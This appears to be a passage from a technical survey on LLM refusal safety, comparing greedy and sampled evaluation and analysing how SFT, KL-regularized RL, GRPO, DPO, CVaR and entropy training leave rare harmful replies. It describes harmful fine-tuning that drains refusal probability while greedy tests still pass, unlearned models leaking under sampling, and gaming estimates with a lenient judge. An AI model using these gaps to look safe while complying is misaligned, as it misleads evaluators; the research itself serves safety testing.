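Other industries set risk limits for a given severity of harm and unit of exposure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 10⁻⁶. If a chatbot with p = 10⁻⁹, the same figure as the aviation limit, received a billion harmful requests a day, it would give an average of one harmful reply a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the reply contains.

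AI developers rarely set limits of this kind. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. The paper contrasts this with traditional risk management, which combines severity with likelihood and separates the risk before safeguards from the risk that remains after them. In the formula above, p is part of the risk before safeguards, and p × s is part of the risk that remains.

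Koessler and colleagues argue that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to settle decisions by themselves, and recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. They also warn that a numerical limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. A company could easily lower p by using a more lenient judge, without changing the model.

### When no single harmful reply is likely

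Some researchers use a third standard, under which a model is safe on a request if no single harmful reply is too likely. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) define it in *LLM Jailbreak Oracle*, which they presented at the MLSys conference in 2026 as *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*. The model fails if there is some reply y, m tokens long, for which

h(y) = 1 and P(y | x) ≥ τ(m)

Lin and colleagues adjust the threshold for length by setting τ(m) = ε × L(m), where the tester chooses ε and L(m) is the average probability of the first m tokens of a sampled reply. One harmful reply with a probability above the threshold proves that the model fails.

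A model can pass this test and still often give harmful replies. Suppose the threshold is 0.001 and the model has 10,000 possible harmful replies to a request, each with a probability of 0.00005. Each is far below the threshold, but their total probability is 0.5, so the model gives a harmful reply half the time. Failing the test is more informative, because the total probability of harmful replies must be at least as large as the probability of the one reply that failed.

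Any particular long reply has a negligible probability, whether or not it is harmful. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures a model's branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Safety and instruction tuning typically cut this number by a factor of two to five, and the paper reports 1.28 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on science and mathematics questions. Over 200 tokens, that amounts to 1.28²⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10²¹, different replies, so a typical reply of that length would have a probability of around 4 × 10⁻²². Refusals may vary less than answers to science questions, but compliant replies probably vary about as much. A tester who ignored every reply with a probability below one in a million would therefore ignore almost all long replies, including harmful ones.

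The best measurements of this effect come from work on memorised text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 1 13B a passage from *The Great Gatsby* to continue. The book's exact next words had a probability of 0.1431, and adding two near-identical versions raised the total to 0.3579. In some cases the exact text had no measurable probability, but its near-copies together had more than 0.85.

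These near-copies differ by a few tokens, but harmful replies can differ far more and still give the same help. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed sentence as a stand-in for harm. They point out that this measure misses equally harmful sentences that give the same instructions in a different order.

The relative threshold avoids some of this trouble but adds another problem, because whether a model passes can depend on how much its refusals vary. For example, two models might each comply with probability 0.1, spread over 1,000 wordings with a probability of 0.0001 each. The first always refuses in the same sentence, which has a probability of 0.9. The second spreads its refusals over 9,000 wordings with a probability of 0.0001 each. If all the replies have the same length, L is about 0.81 for the first model and 0.0001 for the second. With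 ε = 0.001, the thresholds are 0.00081 and 0.0000001, so the first model passes and the second fails, even though they are equally likely to comply.

### Two models in opposite order

Suppose model A refuses every harmful request under greedy decoding but has p = 1% on each of them, while model B always complies with 0.1% of harmful requests and has p = 0 on the rest. (In practice, p on the rest would be very small rather than zero, unless truncation removed every harmful reply.) A is safer by the modal standard, because only B ever complies under greedy decoding. B is safer by the distributional standard if the tester averages p across requests, because it gives a tenth as many harmful replies. Other ways of summarising p can reverse that ranking.

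| Measure | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with a harmful greedy reply | 0% | 0.1% | A |
| Average p over requests | 1% | 0.1% | B |
| Requests with p above 0.5% | 100% | 0.1% | B |
| Requests with p above 5% | 0% | 0.1% | A |
| Largest p on any request | 1% | 100% | A |
| Chance of a harmful reply in 90 samples on one random request | 60% | 0.1% | B |

Changing only the threshold can reverse which model is judged safer. If 0.5% is the most that counts as negligible, A fails on every request and B on one in 1,000. If the limit is 5%, A passes on every request and B still fails on the same few. Judging each model by its most likely reply would probably also favour A, because A's 1% chance of a harmful reply may be spread over many wordings, while B's most likely reply to the requests it fails on is harmful.

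Someone who keeps trying can get a harmful reply from A to almost any request, since 459 samples give a 99% chance of one. B never gives a harmful reply to 999 requests out of 1,000, however often someone tries, but anyone who happens to send one of the remaining requests gets a harmful reply on the first attempt.

Small tests can miss either problem. A greedy test never finds A's harmful replies, and sampling one reply to each of 100 requests misses them 37% of the time. A random list of 100 requests contains none of B's bad ones about 90% of the time, and then sampling more replies to those requests won't reveal the problem. Once a tester finds one of B's bad requests, the harmful reply is easy to reproduce, and a developer can train the model on that request or block it. This doesn't work for A, because its harmful replies aren't tied to particular requests.

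B's advantage also depends on which harmful requests users send. If B's bad requests made up 5% of those requests, instead of 0.1%, B would give harmful replies five times as often as A.

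## What training objectives do to the most likely reply and to the rest

To train a model to refuse harmful requests, a developer needs an objective, which is a number that training tries to raise or lower. The common objectives depend on the probabilities of all replies, so in theory they fit the distributional standard better than the modal one. In practice, most of them change the model strongly until refusal is the most likely kind of reply, and then have less and less effect on the harmful replies that remain.

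### Supervised training on refusals

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on an example reply y is −log P(y | x), with natural logarithms, and training lowers the average loss. Suppose that every example reply to a harmful request is a refusal and that any reply other than a refusal is harmful. The average loss then has two parts:

loss = −log(1 − p) + the loss from predicting the exact wording of the refusal

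The first part is zero only when p is zero, so in principle this objective suits the distributional standard. A model that minimised the loss would reproduce the proportions in its examples, so if one example in 1,000 mistakenly showed compliance, the loss would be lowest at p = 0.001.

But small values of p barely affect the loss. The first part is 0.69 when p is 50%, 0.01 when p is 1% and 0.001 when p is 0.1%. If the example refusals come in ten equally common wordings, the second part can't fall below 2.3, so a developer who watches the total would hardly notice whether p is 1% or 0.1%.

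The pressure on p also weakens as p falls. Training works on the model's scores, which set the log-odds of compliance, log(p/(1 − p)). The slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds is p, so training pushes a fiftieth as hard at p = 1% as at p = 50%. In a simplified model with a fixed learning rate, lowering p from 50% to 1% takes about 103 units of training, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 1,005. These figures are not forecasts, because real optimisers rescale their steps and each step changes many replies at once. But because the pressure weakens, a model can learn to refuse early in training and still comply once in a few hundred samples at the end.

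### The optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement training

Reinforcement training raises the average reward, where r(y) is the scoring system's rating of reply y. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference model, from which the training starts. The penalty is a multiple, β, of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

J = the average of r(y) − β × KL(P, P_ref)

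KL(P, P_ref) = the sum of P(y | x) × log(P(y | x)/P_ref(y | x)) over every reply y

The distribution that maximises J has a simple formula. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J = −β × the sum of P(y | x) × log[P(y | x)/(P_ref(y | x) × exp(r(y)/β))]

Let Z be the sum of P_ref(y | x) × exp(r(y)/β) over every reply, and define

P*(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) × exp(r(y)/β)/Z

Then J = β log Z − β × KL(P, P*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J is largest when P equals P*. Each reply's probability is then its reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) trace this result to information theory from the 1960s and 1970s and credit Korbak and colleagues with pointing it out for language models in 2022.

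Every reply that is possible under the reference model stays possible at the optimum, so p never reaches zero. Its size depends on the gap between the rewards for safe and harmful replies. If all safe replies earn one reward and all harmful replies earn a lower one, then

p/(1 − p) = [p_ref/(1 − p_ref)] × exp(−gap/β)

where p_ref is the reference model's harmful mass. The table gives the gap that each value of p requires.

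| Harmful mass p at the optimum | Gap if 90% of reference replies are harmful | Gap if 10% are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2β | None needed |
| 1% | 6.8β | 2.4β |
| 0.1% | 9.1β | 4.7β |
| 10⁻⁴ | 11.4β | 7.0β |
| 10⁻⁶ | 16.0β | 11.6β |

If the reference model complies 90% of the time, a reward gap of 2.2β makes refusal and compliance equally likely, and a larger gap makes refusal the most likely kind of reply. Reducing the total probability of harmful replies to one in a million takes a gap of about 16β. Training on the same objective can therefore produce a model that meets both standards or only the modal one, depending on β and the reward gap.

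Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses this case of two reward values and criticises the usual practice of choosing β directly. With rewards of 0 and 1, making 90% of replies valid requires a β of 0.23 if 10% of the starting model's replies are valid, but 0.45 if half are. He suggests choosing a target share of valid replies, estimating the starting share from samples, and calculating β from the two. A developer could set a limit on p in the same way.

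That limit is hard to reach because J is almost flat near its maximum. In the example with a gap of 16β, moving from the reference model to the optimum raises J by about 12.1β. A model that has only reached p = 10⁻⁴ already has all but 0.00036β of that improvement, so the last hundredfold reduction in harmful replies barely raises J.

### When the optimum concentrates

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out that developers often use a very small β. Suppose two replies are equally likely under the reference model, but one has a reward 0.1 higher. With β = 0.001, that reply becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other at the optimum, and almost all the probability goes to the replies with the highest reward. GX-Chen and colleagues treat this as a defect because it removes variety from creative writing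 and from the search for solutions to hard problems.

For refusals, a small β is an advantage only if the scoring system gives every harmful reply a lower score than the safe ones. If it does, then at β = 0.001 the reward gap of 16β needed for a harmful mass of one in a million is only 0.016, and the most likely kind of reply has nearly all the probability. But if the system scores one oddly worded harmful reply 0.1 above every refusal, that reply has almost all the probability at the optimum, even if its probability under the reference model is only 10⁻¹².

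Reward models make errors of this kind. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and had them score the same replies from 1 to 20. On safety prompts, the gap between the scores of the accepted and rejected replies had a median variance of 0.85 across the ten models, or a standard deviation of about 0.9. If β were 0.1 on that scale, an error of 0.9 in the gap would change the odds of a harmful reply at the optimum by a factor of about 8,000.

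The form of the penalty matters too. The KL divergence above averages over the trained model's replies, and with 10% safe replies in the reference model, it can't exceed 2.3 for a model that only removes the harmful ones. GX-Chen and colleagues also analyse the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's replies instead. The optimum is then

P(y | x) = β × P_ref(y | x)/(Λ − r(y))

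where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the same reference model, in which 90% of replies are harmful, a gap of 1.6β now makes refusal and compliance equally likely. That is less than the 2.2β needed before. But a harmful mass of one in a million takes a gap of about 900,000β instead of 16β, because the forward penalty grows without limit as the model gives up replies that were common in the reference model. The two penalties would look similar in a test of the most likely kind of reply, yet they differ enormously in the rare ones. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, GRPO, a widely used training method, may have estimated the forward penalty by accident.

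Some developers leave out the penalty for departing from the reference model. Dymetman notes that with rewards of 0 and 1, every distribution with only valid replies then has the same average reward, whether it produces one sentence or a thousand. With a small penalty, the ideal result would be the reference model with its invalid replies removed and the proportions among the valid ones unchanged, but a real network may be unable to represent that distribution. In Dymetman's toy model with 27 possible outputs, nine of them valid, weakening the penalty raised the share of valid outputs to almost 100% but put 97% of the probability on a single output. Something similar may help explain why safety-tuned models repeat a few stock refusals.

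Methods that restore variety can also restore harmful replies. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes adjusting rewards only above a quality threshold, which spreads probability over good replies but not poor ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides each outcome's reward by its probability, so that, without a penalty, probabilities end up proportional to rewards. If refusal had a reward of 0.99 and compliance 0.01, the model would comply 1% of the time. Sampling in proportion to reward is reasonable for two solutions to a puzzle, but complying with a dangerous request 1% of the time may be far too often.

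### Replies that training never samples

The formula for the optimum assumes that training can adjust the probability of every reply. In practice, most reinforcement training is on-policy, which means that the model learns from rollouts, which are replies generated by its current version. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) explains that this training directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only if the model happens to sample it. Otherwise, the probability falls only indirectly, because other replies gain probability or because the model generalises from similar bad replies.

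If a model's probability of giving a harmful reply to a request is 10⁻⁴, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 rollouts will contain no harmful replies. About 30,000 rollouts are needed for a 95% chance of at least one. As training lowers this probability, it leaves fewer harmful samples to learn from.

GRPO makes this especially clear. For each request, it samples a group of replies and computes

signal for reply i = (its reward − the group's average reward)/the group's standard deviation

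When every reply in a group gets the same reward, the training signal is zero. If 1% of replies are harmful and each group has eight replies, 92% of groups contain no harmful reply, so a yes-or-no safety reward provides no training signal in those groups. In a group with one harmful reply and seven safe ones, the harmful reply gets a signal of −2.65 and each safe reply gets +0.38. A finer reward, such as one that scores the tone of refusals, would give a signal in every group, but in most groups that signal would reflect only tone.

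A group can also contain some harmful replies and miss the rarest sort. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derive the chance of this for rare correct answers to reasoning problems, which training can lose because it only sees the common ones. Let μ be the total probability of correct answers, τ the probability of a rare subset of them and N the group size. The chance that a group has mixed rewards but contains nothing from the rare subset is

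(1 − τ)ᴺ − (μ − τ)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ

The algebra is the same if μ stands for harmful replies and τ for a rare kind of harmful reply. Suppose a model gives harmful replies 20% of the time, including 1% of the rare kind, such as harmful advice presented as fiction.

| Group size N | Chance that training updates the model without seeing the unusual sort |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30% |
| 8 | 75% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 512 | 0.6% |

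The replies in a very small group often all get the same reward, so the group causes no update. Very large groups usually include unusual failures. Groups of intermediate size do worst because they update the model often but contain mainly common failures.

Plyusov and colleagues worry that training will make correct answers outside the sample less likely. The same effect on harmful replies would improve safety, but in their simplified analysis, training changes an unsampled reply's score in proportion to the reply's probability, so the change is tiny for rare replies. Their remedy could even make safety worse. It gives less weight to groups of sampled replies with a high success rate, which helped preserve rare correct answers on mathematics problems. In safety training, one setting of the method would give a group with seven safe replies and one harmful one an eighth of its usual weight,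 even though rare harmful replies appear in such groups.

Zhao and colleagues measured the slowdown in a case small enough to calculate exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to continue the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and used a toxicity classifier for the reward. Because the outputs were so short, they could add up the probabilities of all outputs that contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning methods cut this total quickly at first and then made little further progress. A method that sought out bad outputs reached a much lower total with nearly the same average reward, so a developer who tracked only the average reward could not have told the two models apart.

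### What a preference pair leaves out

Preference training avoids rollouts and learns from pairs of given replies. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, the loss for a better reply y₊ and a worse reply y₋ is

loss = −log[1/(1 + exp(−m))]

m = β × [log(P(y₊ | x)/P_ref(y₊ | x)) − log(P(y₋ | x)/P_ref(y₋ | x))]

The loss falls as m rises, so training raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* treats the formula for P* as the starting point of DPO. With ideal data on every possible pair, DPO should therefore reach the same optimum as KL-regularized reinforcement learning, but real datasets contain only a few pairs for each request.

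The loss on a single pair places no limit on p. Suppose a refusal and a harmful reply each start with a probability of 0.010, and training lowers the refusal to 0.001 and the harmful reply to 0.00001. The loss has improved because the refusal is now 100 times as likely as the harmful reply, even though the refusal is less likely than before. The two replies have lost about 0.019 of probability, which must go to other replies. The loss is the same whether those are differently worded refusals or harmful replies that aren't in the dataset.

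Zhao and colleagues also argue that DPO may not teach a model to avoid bad outputs that are missing or rare in its data. DPO can still help meet the distributional standard, because a model that learns from one pair usually changes its replies to similar requests too. How far p falls then depends on this generalisation, which has to be measured.

### Probability that drains away behind a refusal

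Later training can also undo safety tuning without changing the most likely reply. *The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding*, presented at a workshop at the 2026 ICML conference, describes a case of this with Booster, a defence that developers apply during safety tuning to keep a model safe even if someone later fine-tunes it on harmful examples. After such fine-tuning, the defended model still looked safe under greedy decoding but was unsafe under sampling. Probability had moved from refusal tokens to compliant ones, while the top token stayed the same. The paper calls this "compliant leakage".

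Harmful fine-tuning could in this way turn a model that nearly always refuses into the one in the earlier example, which opens with "I" at probability 0.40 and refuses under greedy decoding but complies in 60% of samples. The paper attributes the leakage to safeguards like Booster's, which look one training step ahead and treat each token separately, so they miss a gradual shift over many steps. It proposes penalising the leakage over the whole course of the harmful training, during the later fine-tuning, and this consistently reduced harm under sampling.

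*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measures such shifts in code-generating models by adding up the probabilities of 22 refusal openings for each request. Across five models, the total fell from 0.52–0.92 before harmful fine-tuning to 0.03–0.07 after it. The paper's defence, SAFEHOLD, recovered 63% to 83% of the loss, giving totals of 0.34–0.77 after the same fine-tuning. At 0.34, a refusal opening could still rank first, so the defence might appear completely successful in a greedy test.

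Adding up opening probabilities can detect leakage with little compute, because it doesn't require sampling full replies. It estimates p only roughly, because the list misses some refusals and the opening words don't determine the rest of the reply.

### Training on the distribution itself

One way to close the gap between the most likely reply and the rest is to make the model's replies to sensitive requests less varied. Scholten and colleagues do this by lowering the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. They developed the method for unlearning, which means making a model forget particular information. They add the average entropy on the material to be forgotten to an ordinary unlearning loss, so training lowers it. A small term with the opposite sign keeps entropy up on other material,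 so the model's ordinary answers stay varied.

The main objection to lowering entropy is that it reinforces the most likely reply, whether or not that reply is safe. The earlier model opens with "I" at probability 0.40 and refuses, while three compliant openings share 0.60. Lowering the entropy of the first token makes "I" more likely and the other three less likely, so p falls from 60% towards zero. If "Sure" has 0.40 and three refusal openings share 0.60, the same training raises p from 40% towards 100%. Entropy training makes the modal and distributional standards agree by concentrating probability on the reply that was already most likely. It is safe only once another loss has made that reply safe, so it makes sense as an addition to such a loss rather than a replacement.

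Training a model to favour one reply to sensitive requests has a drawback even when that reply is safe. The model may give the same short refusal to every sensitive request, even where a partial answer or a suggestion adapted to the user would be safe and more useful. Keeping entropy high on ordinary requests is a possible remedy, but it requires a clear boundary between ordinary and sensitive requests, and many requests are near that boundary.

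Risk-averse training changes which replies count. Instead of the average reward over all replies, it raises the average over the worst share of them, α, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a way to make a model avoid low-reward replies in the tail. If safe replies earn 1 and harmful ones 0, and p is below α, then

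CVaR = 1 − p/α

With α = 5%, reducing p from 1% to 0.1% raises CVaR from 0.80 to 0.98, while the ordinary average rises only from 0.99 to 0.999. But when p is above 5%, the worst 5% of replies are all harmful, so CVaR is zero and a small improvement doesn't change it. Developers therefore have to start with a larger α and reduce it during training.

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model trained with risk-averse finetuning avoided harmful outputs better than one trained with standard reinforcement learning. Its text became less predictable to a language model, which can be a sign of lower quality, but on one task it was still more predictable than text from GPT-2, the older model used for comparison.

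The next table compares how strongly several objectives push down the log-odds of compliance. It assumes only two kinds of reply, with rewards of 1 and 0 and no KL penalty.

| Objective | Push at p = 50% | Push at p = 1% | Push at p = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised loss on refusals | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.000001 |
| Average reward | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.000001 |
| Entropy | 0 | 0.045 | 0.000014 |
| CVaR with α = 5% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.00002 |
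| Logarithm of p | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

Entropy and CVaR push several times harder than the ordinary objectives when harmful replies are rare, but their push still fades almost in proportion to p, the probability of a harmful reply. An objective that lowered the logarithm of p would keep pushing at full strength. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) uses the mirror image of this objective, giving extra weight to rare replies with high rewards. Two problems make the logarithmic objective unattractive as it stands. First, training would have to multiply the signal from each harmful sample by 1/p. At p = 10⁻⁴, about nine in ten batches of 1,000 samples would contain no harmful replies to learn from, and the rest would bring corrections 10,000 times the usual size. Second, the logarithm has no lower limit, so training would keep sacrificing other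 goals to reduce p even when p was already negligible.

### Finding the rare replies to train on

Reweighting the sampled replies doesn't help if none of them are harmful. The worst 5% of the batch are then the lowest-scoring refusals, and CVaR training will improve those. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a second model to produce low-reward replies that the main model might plausibly give, and then lower the main model's probability of producing them while continuing ordinary reinforcement training.

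They tested this on models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, with replies of up to 20 and 100 tokens. The method gave a better trade-off between average performance and a low rate of bad outputs than standard training did, even though it made half as many updates to the main model from the same number of samples. The advantage depended on training for long enough. With a weaker KL penalty, when the models were still improving, standard training with twice as many updates did better.

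The method may also be hardest to apply where it matters most, because the second model has little to learn from a model that already rarely gives bad outputs. A capable second model would itself be a harmful system that could leak or be stolen.

The variety of the harmful examples matters as well as their number. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, compared safety training on harmful replies collected in three ways. Attempts to obtain a harmful reply still succeeded 24% of the time after training on replies chosen to differ in meaning, 36% after training on ordinary random samples, and 41% after training on the output of a search method that varies the wording. This fits the calculation for groups of rollouts, since a collection dominated by one common failure teaches the model little about the others. But 24% is still a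 high rate, and training on known failures does not guarantee that the model will avoid those no one has found.

### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

All of these objectives reduce harm without specifying how much is acceptable. Safe RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, sets a limit. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it, developers train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and the harm score is called the cost. They then maximise helpfulness, with the usual KL penalty, while keeping the average cost at or below a threshold τ.

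If the cost were the judge's label h(y), the average cost would be the average of p over requests, and the condition would be the distributional standard with a threshold of τ. In practice, the cost is a score that can be negative, so very safe replies can offset harmful ones. For example, if the threshold is −10, a model with a cost of −11 on 99% of its replies and +50 on the other 1% meets the condition, because its average cost is −10.39. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model satisfies its safety constraint. This addresses the risk that a model passes because of a lucky sample, but a guarantee about an average cost still allows very safe replies to offset harmful ones.

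*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the average with a condition on the whole distribution of costs, called stochastic dominance. In its basic form, this requires the trained model to be no more likely than a comparison distribution to exceed any given cost level, so extra-safe replies can't make up for a worse tail. A model can meet this condition and still have a large p if the comparison distribution is poor.

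The condition also has to be checked on samples. The paper's experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B with two sampled replies per request. If p were 0.001 on every request, only about one pair in 500 would contain a harmful reply.

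## What a test with one greedy reply sees and what repeated sampling adds

Safety training makes harmful replies less likely but leaves some of them possible. Many testers check for them by sending each harmful request once, decoding greedily and counting the harmful replies. Joshi and colleagues describe greedy decoding as the de facto standard in many safety evaluations. Other researchers have sampled hundreds or thousands of replies to each request and found replies judged harmful for many requests where the greedy reply had passed. Part of that increase is real, and part comes from judge errors, because grading more replies per request makes it more likely that at least one harmless reply is labeled harmful.

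### Why testers ask only once

A greedy test takes little compute and is fairly reproducible. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers rely on greedy tests of unlearning because they are deterministic and reproducible, and that they also make methods easy to compare.

Greedy decoding also removes sampling noise. Suppose a model, when sampled, has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply to each of 300 requests, and all its greedy replies are refusals. A tester who uses greedy decoding will count no harmful replies in any run. A tester who samples one reply per request will count three on average, but will count none in about one run in 20 and six or more in some others.

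As the earlier examples showed, that stability is no evidence that p is low. The sampled count is noisy but centred on the right value, and more replies reduce the noise. With ten samples per request, the tester would count about 30 harmful replies in 3,000, with a standard deviation of about five. Lowering the temperature to get steadier results has a milder version of the same flaw, because the estimate becomes more precise but may describe a different distribution from the one users get.

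Testing one greedy reply is different from testing one sampled reply, although both tests use one reply per request. A sampled reply is harmful with probability p, while the probability that the greedy reply is harmful is either 0 or 1, apart from rounding errors. Joshi and colleagues treat the two tests as the same when they plot the risk from k samples and label the curve for k = 1 as greedy evaluation.

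Angell and colleagues mention several studies of misaligned behaviour that used hundreds of samples per input, and argue that this is probably still too few. The table shows the probability of getting at least one harmful reply in tests of different sizes, using the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Harmful mass p | 1 reply | 100 replies | 1,024 replies | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
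| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

About 300 samples will usually include at least one unsafe reply if the request produces one 1% of the time, but would do so only 26% of the time if the rate were 0.1%.

### Ten thousand replies to each request

Angell and colleagues compared the two kinds of test directly. They sent five safety-tuned models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT collection as written, with no attempt to trick the models. Each model gave one greedy reply per request and then 10,000 replies sampled at temperature 1, or more than three million replies per model. The StrongREJECT classifier graded all of them, with the usual cut-off of 0.75.

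| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the greedy test, four of the five models look almost perfectly safe. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to five of the 313 requests (1.6%), and Olmo-3-7B to one (0.3%). With repeated sampling, 6 to 60 times as many requests drew a harmful reply.

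The last column gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply, so the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B does not mean that the model complies 74% of the time. The figure would be 74.0% if each of those requests had produced exactly one harmful reply, which would be about one in 13,500 of all the model's replies. It would also be 74.0% if half the replies to each of those requests had been harmful, which would be more than one in three of all replies.

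How the rate climbs is more informative. Angell and colleagues found that it rose steadily for every model as they drew more samples. A request with p = 1% would almost always have produced a harmful reply within the first few hundred samples, so requests that first produced one only after thousands probably have a p of around 0.1% or less. The two standards can disagree about these requests, as they can about the opening example.

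Even 10,000 samples can't prove that a request is safe. For about a quarter of the requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave no reply that the classifier counted as harmful. But a request with a 0.03% chance of a harmful reply per sample would still produce none in 10,000 samples about 5% of the time.

### Averages, and a model that forgot Harry Potter

Scholten and colleagues ran an earlier, smaller comparison on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench. They drew 1,024 replies per request, each 128 tokens long, from Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, with a top-p threshold of 0.9. A classifier estimated the probability that each reply was toxic. For the individual requests they plotted, the average toxicity of the sampled replies was consistently higher than that of the greedy reply.

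This usefully complements the at-least-one rates, because drawing more samples does not by itself raise an average. The second comparison needs more care. It uses an upper limit on p, calculated for all 100 requests with 99% confidence, which was also higher than the greedy results suggested. But such a limit is never zero. A model that gave no harmful reply in 1,024 samples would still get a limit of 0.45%, so part of the gap would appear even for a perfectly safe model.

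Their tests of unlearning show the same gap between greedy and sampled replies. One test used a version of Llama 2 trained to forget everything about Harry Potter, and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. The greedy answers suggested that the knowledge was gone, but for 38% of the questions the upper limit on the probability of a leak was above 10%. With 1,024 samples, a limit above 10% means that at least about 8% of the answers contained the keyword. Someone who asked such a question a dozen times would more likely than not get the keyword at least once.

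Greedy decoding sometimes measures average leakage accurately. For two methods in another of their unlearning tests, average leakage was the same under sampling as under greedy decoding. But the sampled answers varied considerably, and some revealed much more than the greedy answer did.

Reisizadeh and colleagues' explanation is that unlearning often suppresses only the first token of the forgotten answer. Greedy decoding never picks that token, but sampling sometimes does, and the model then continues with the rest of the answer with high confidence. Llama's two replies to the fake-ID request also diverge at an early token.

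### A control that had nothing to leak

Reisizadeh and colleagues also measured how leakage grows with the number of samples. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. When each answer scores either 0 or 1, this is the at-least-one rate. They drew 200 answers per question and estimated the rate for smaller batches from them. If c of the 200 answers leak, the estimate for one question is

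leak@k = 1 − C(200 − c, k)/C(200, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b answers from a. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k that contain no leak. With two leaking answers in 200, the estimate for a batch of 64 is 54%. Averaging over every possible batch gives a steadier figure than drawing one batch of 64.

The results below come from TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors. The researchers sampled answers from models based on Llama-3.2-1B, at temperature 1 without truncation, and used a language model to check whether each answer implied the true one. NPO, BLUR-NPO, LoUK and RULE are unlearning methods.

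| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| After NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| After BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| After LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% |
| After RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |

The control model in the last row had never seen the authors in question, so it had nothing to leak, yet its rate still rose from 17% with one answer to 62% with 128. Some of its answers were presumably lucky guesses, and the automatic check may have accepted some wrong ones. Over the same range, the rate after NPO rose by 54 percentage points and the control's rose by 45, so most of the increase can't be taken as evidence of remembered facts. The difference between the two models is better evidence, and it grew from 4 points to 12.

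One of the paper's examples is a question, based on a news article, about which number will replace 666 on the bus route to Hel in Poland. Three models that had supposedly forgotten the article missed the answer, 669, under greedy decoding, but each produced it in at least one of 64 samples. So did the control model, which was trained without the article but could have guessed the number in 64 tries.

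The leaks after NPO must have been concentrated on some of the questions. If every question had leaked with probability 20.6% per answer, sampling 16 answers to each would have exposed 97.5% of them, but the actual figure was 55.8%.

Two of these results bear on the training methods in the previous section. NPO combined with Scholten and colleagues' entropy penalty leaked slightly more than NPO alone, at 24.6% for one answer and 76.4% for 128. This conflicts with their own experiments on a different model, where the penalty reduced leakage. Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, RULE, samples answers during training and trains against the ones that leak. Its 4.1% is by far the lowest rate in the table, which supports the idea of looking for rare failures and training on them. But RULE picked its training examples with the same kind of automatic score that the evaluation used. The trained model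 also gave the true answer much less often than a model that had never known it, so it seems to have learned to avoid the answer rather than forget it.

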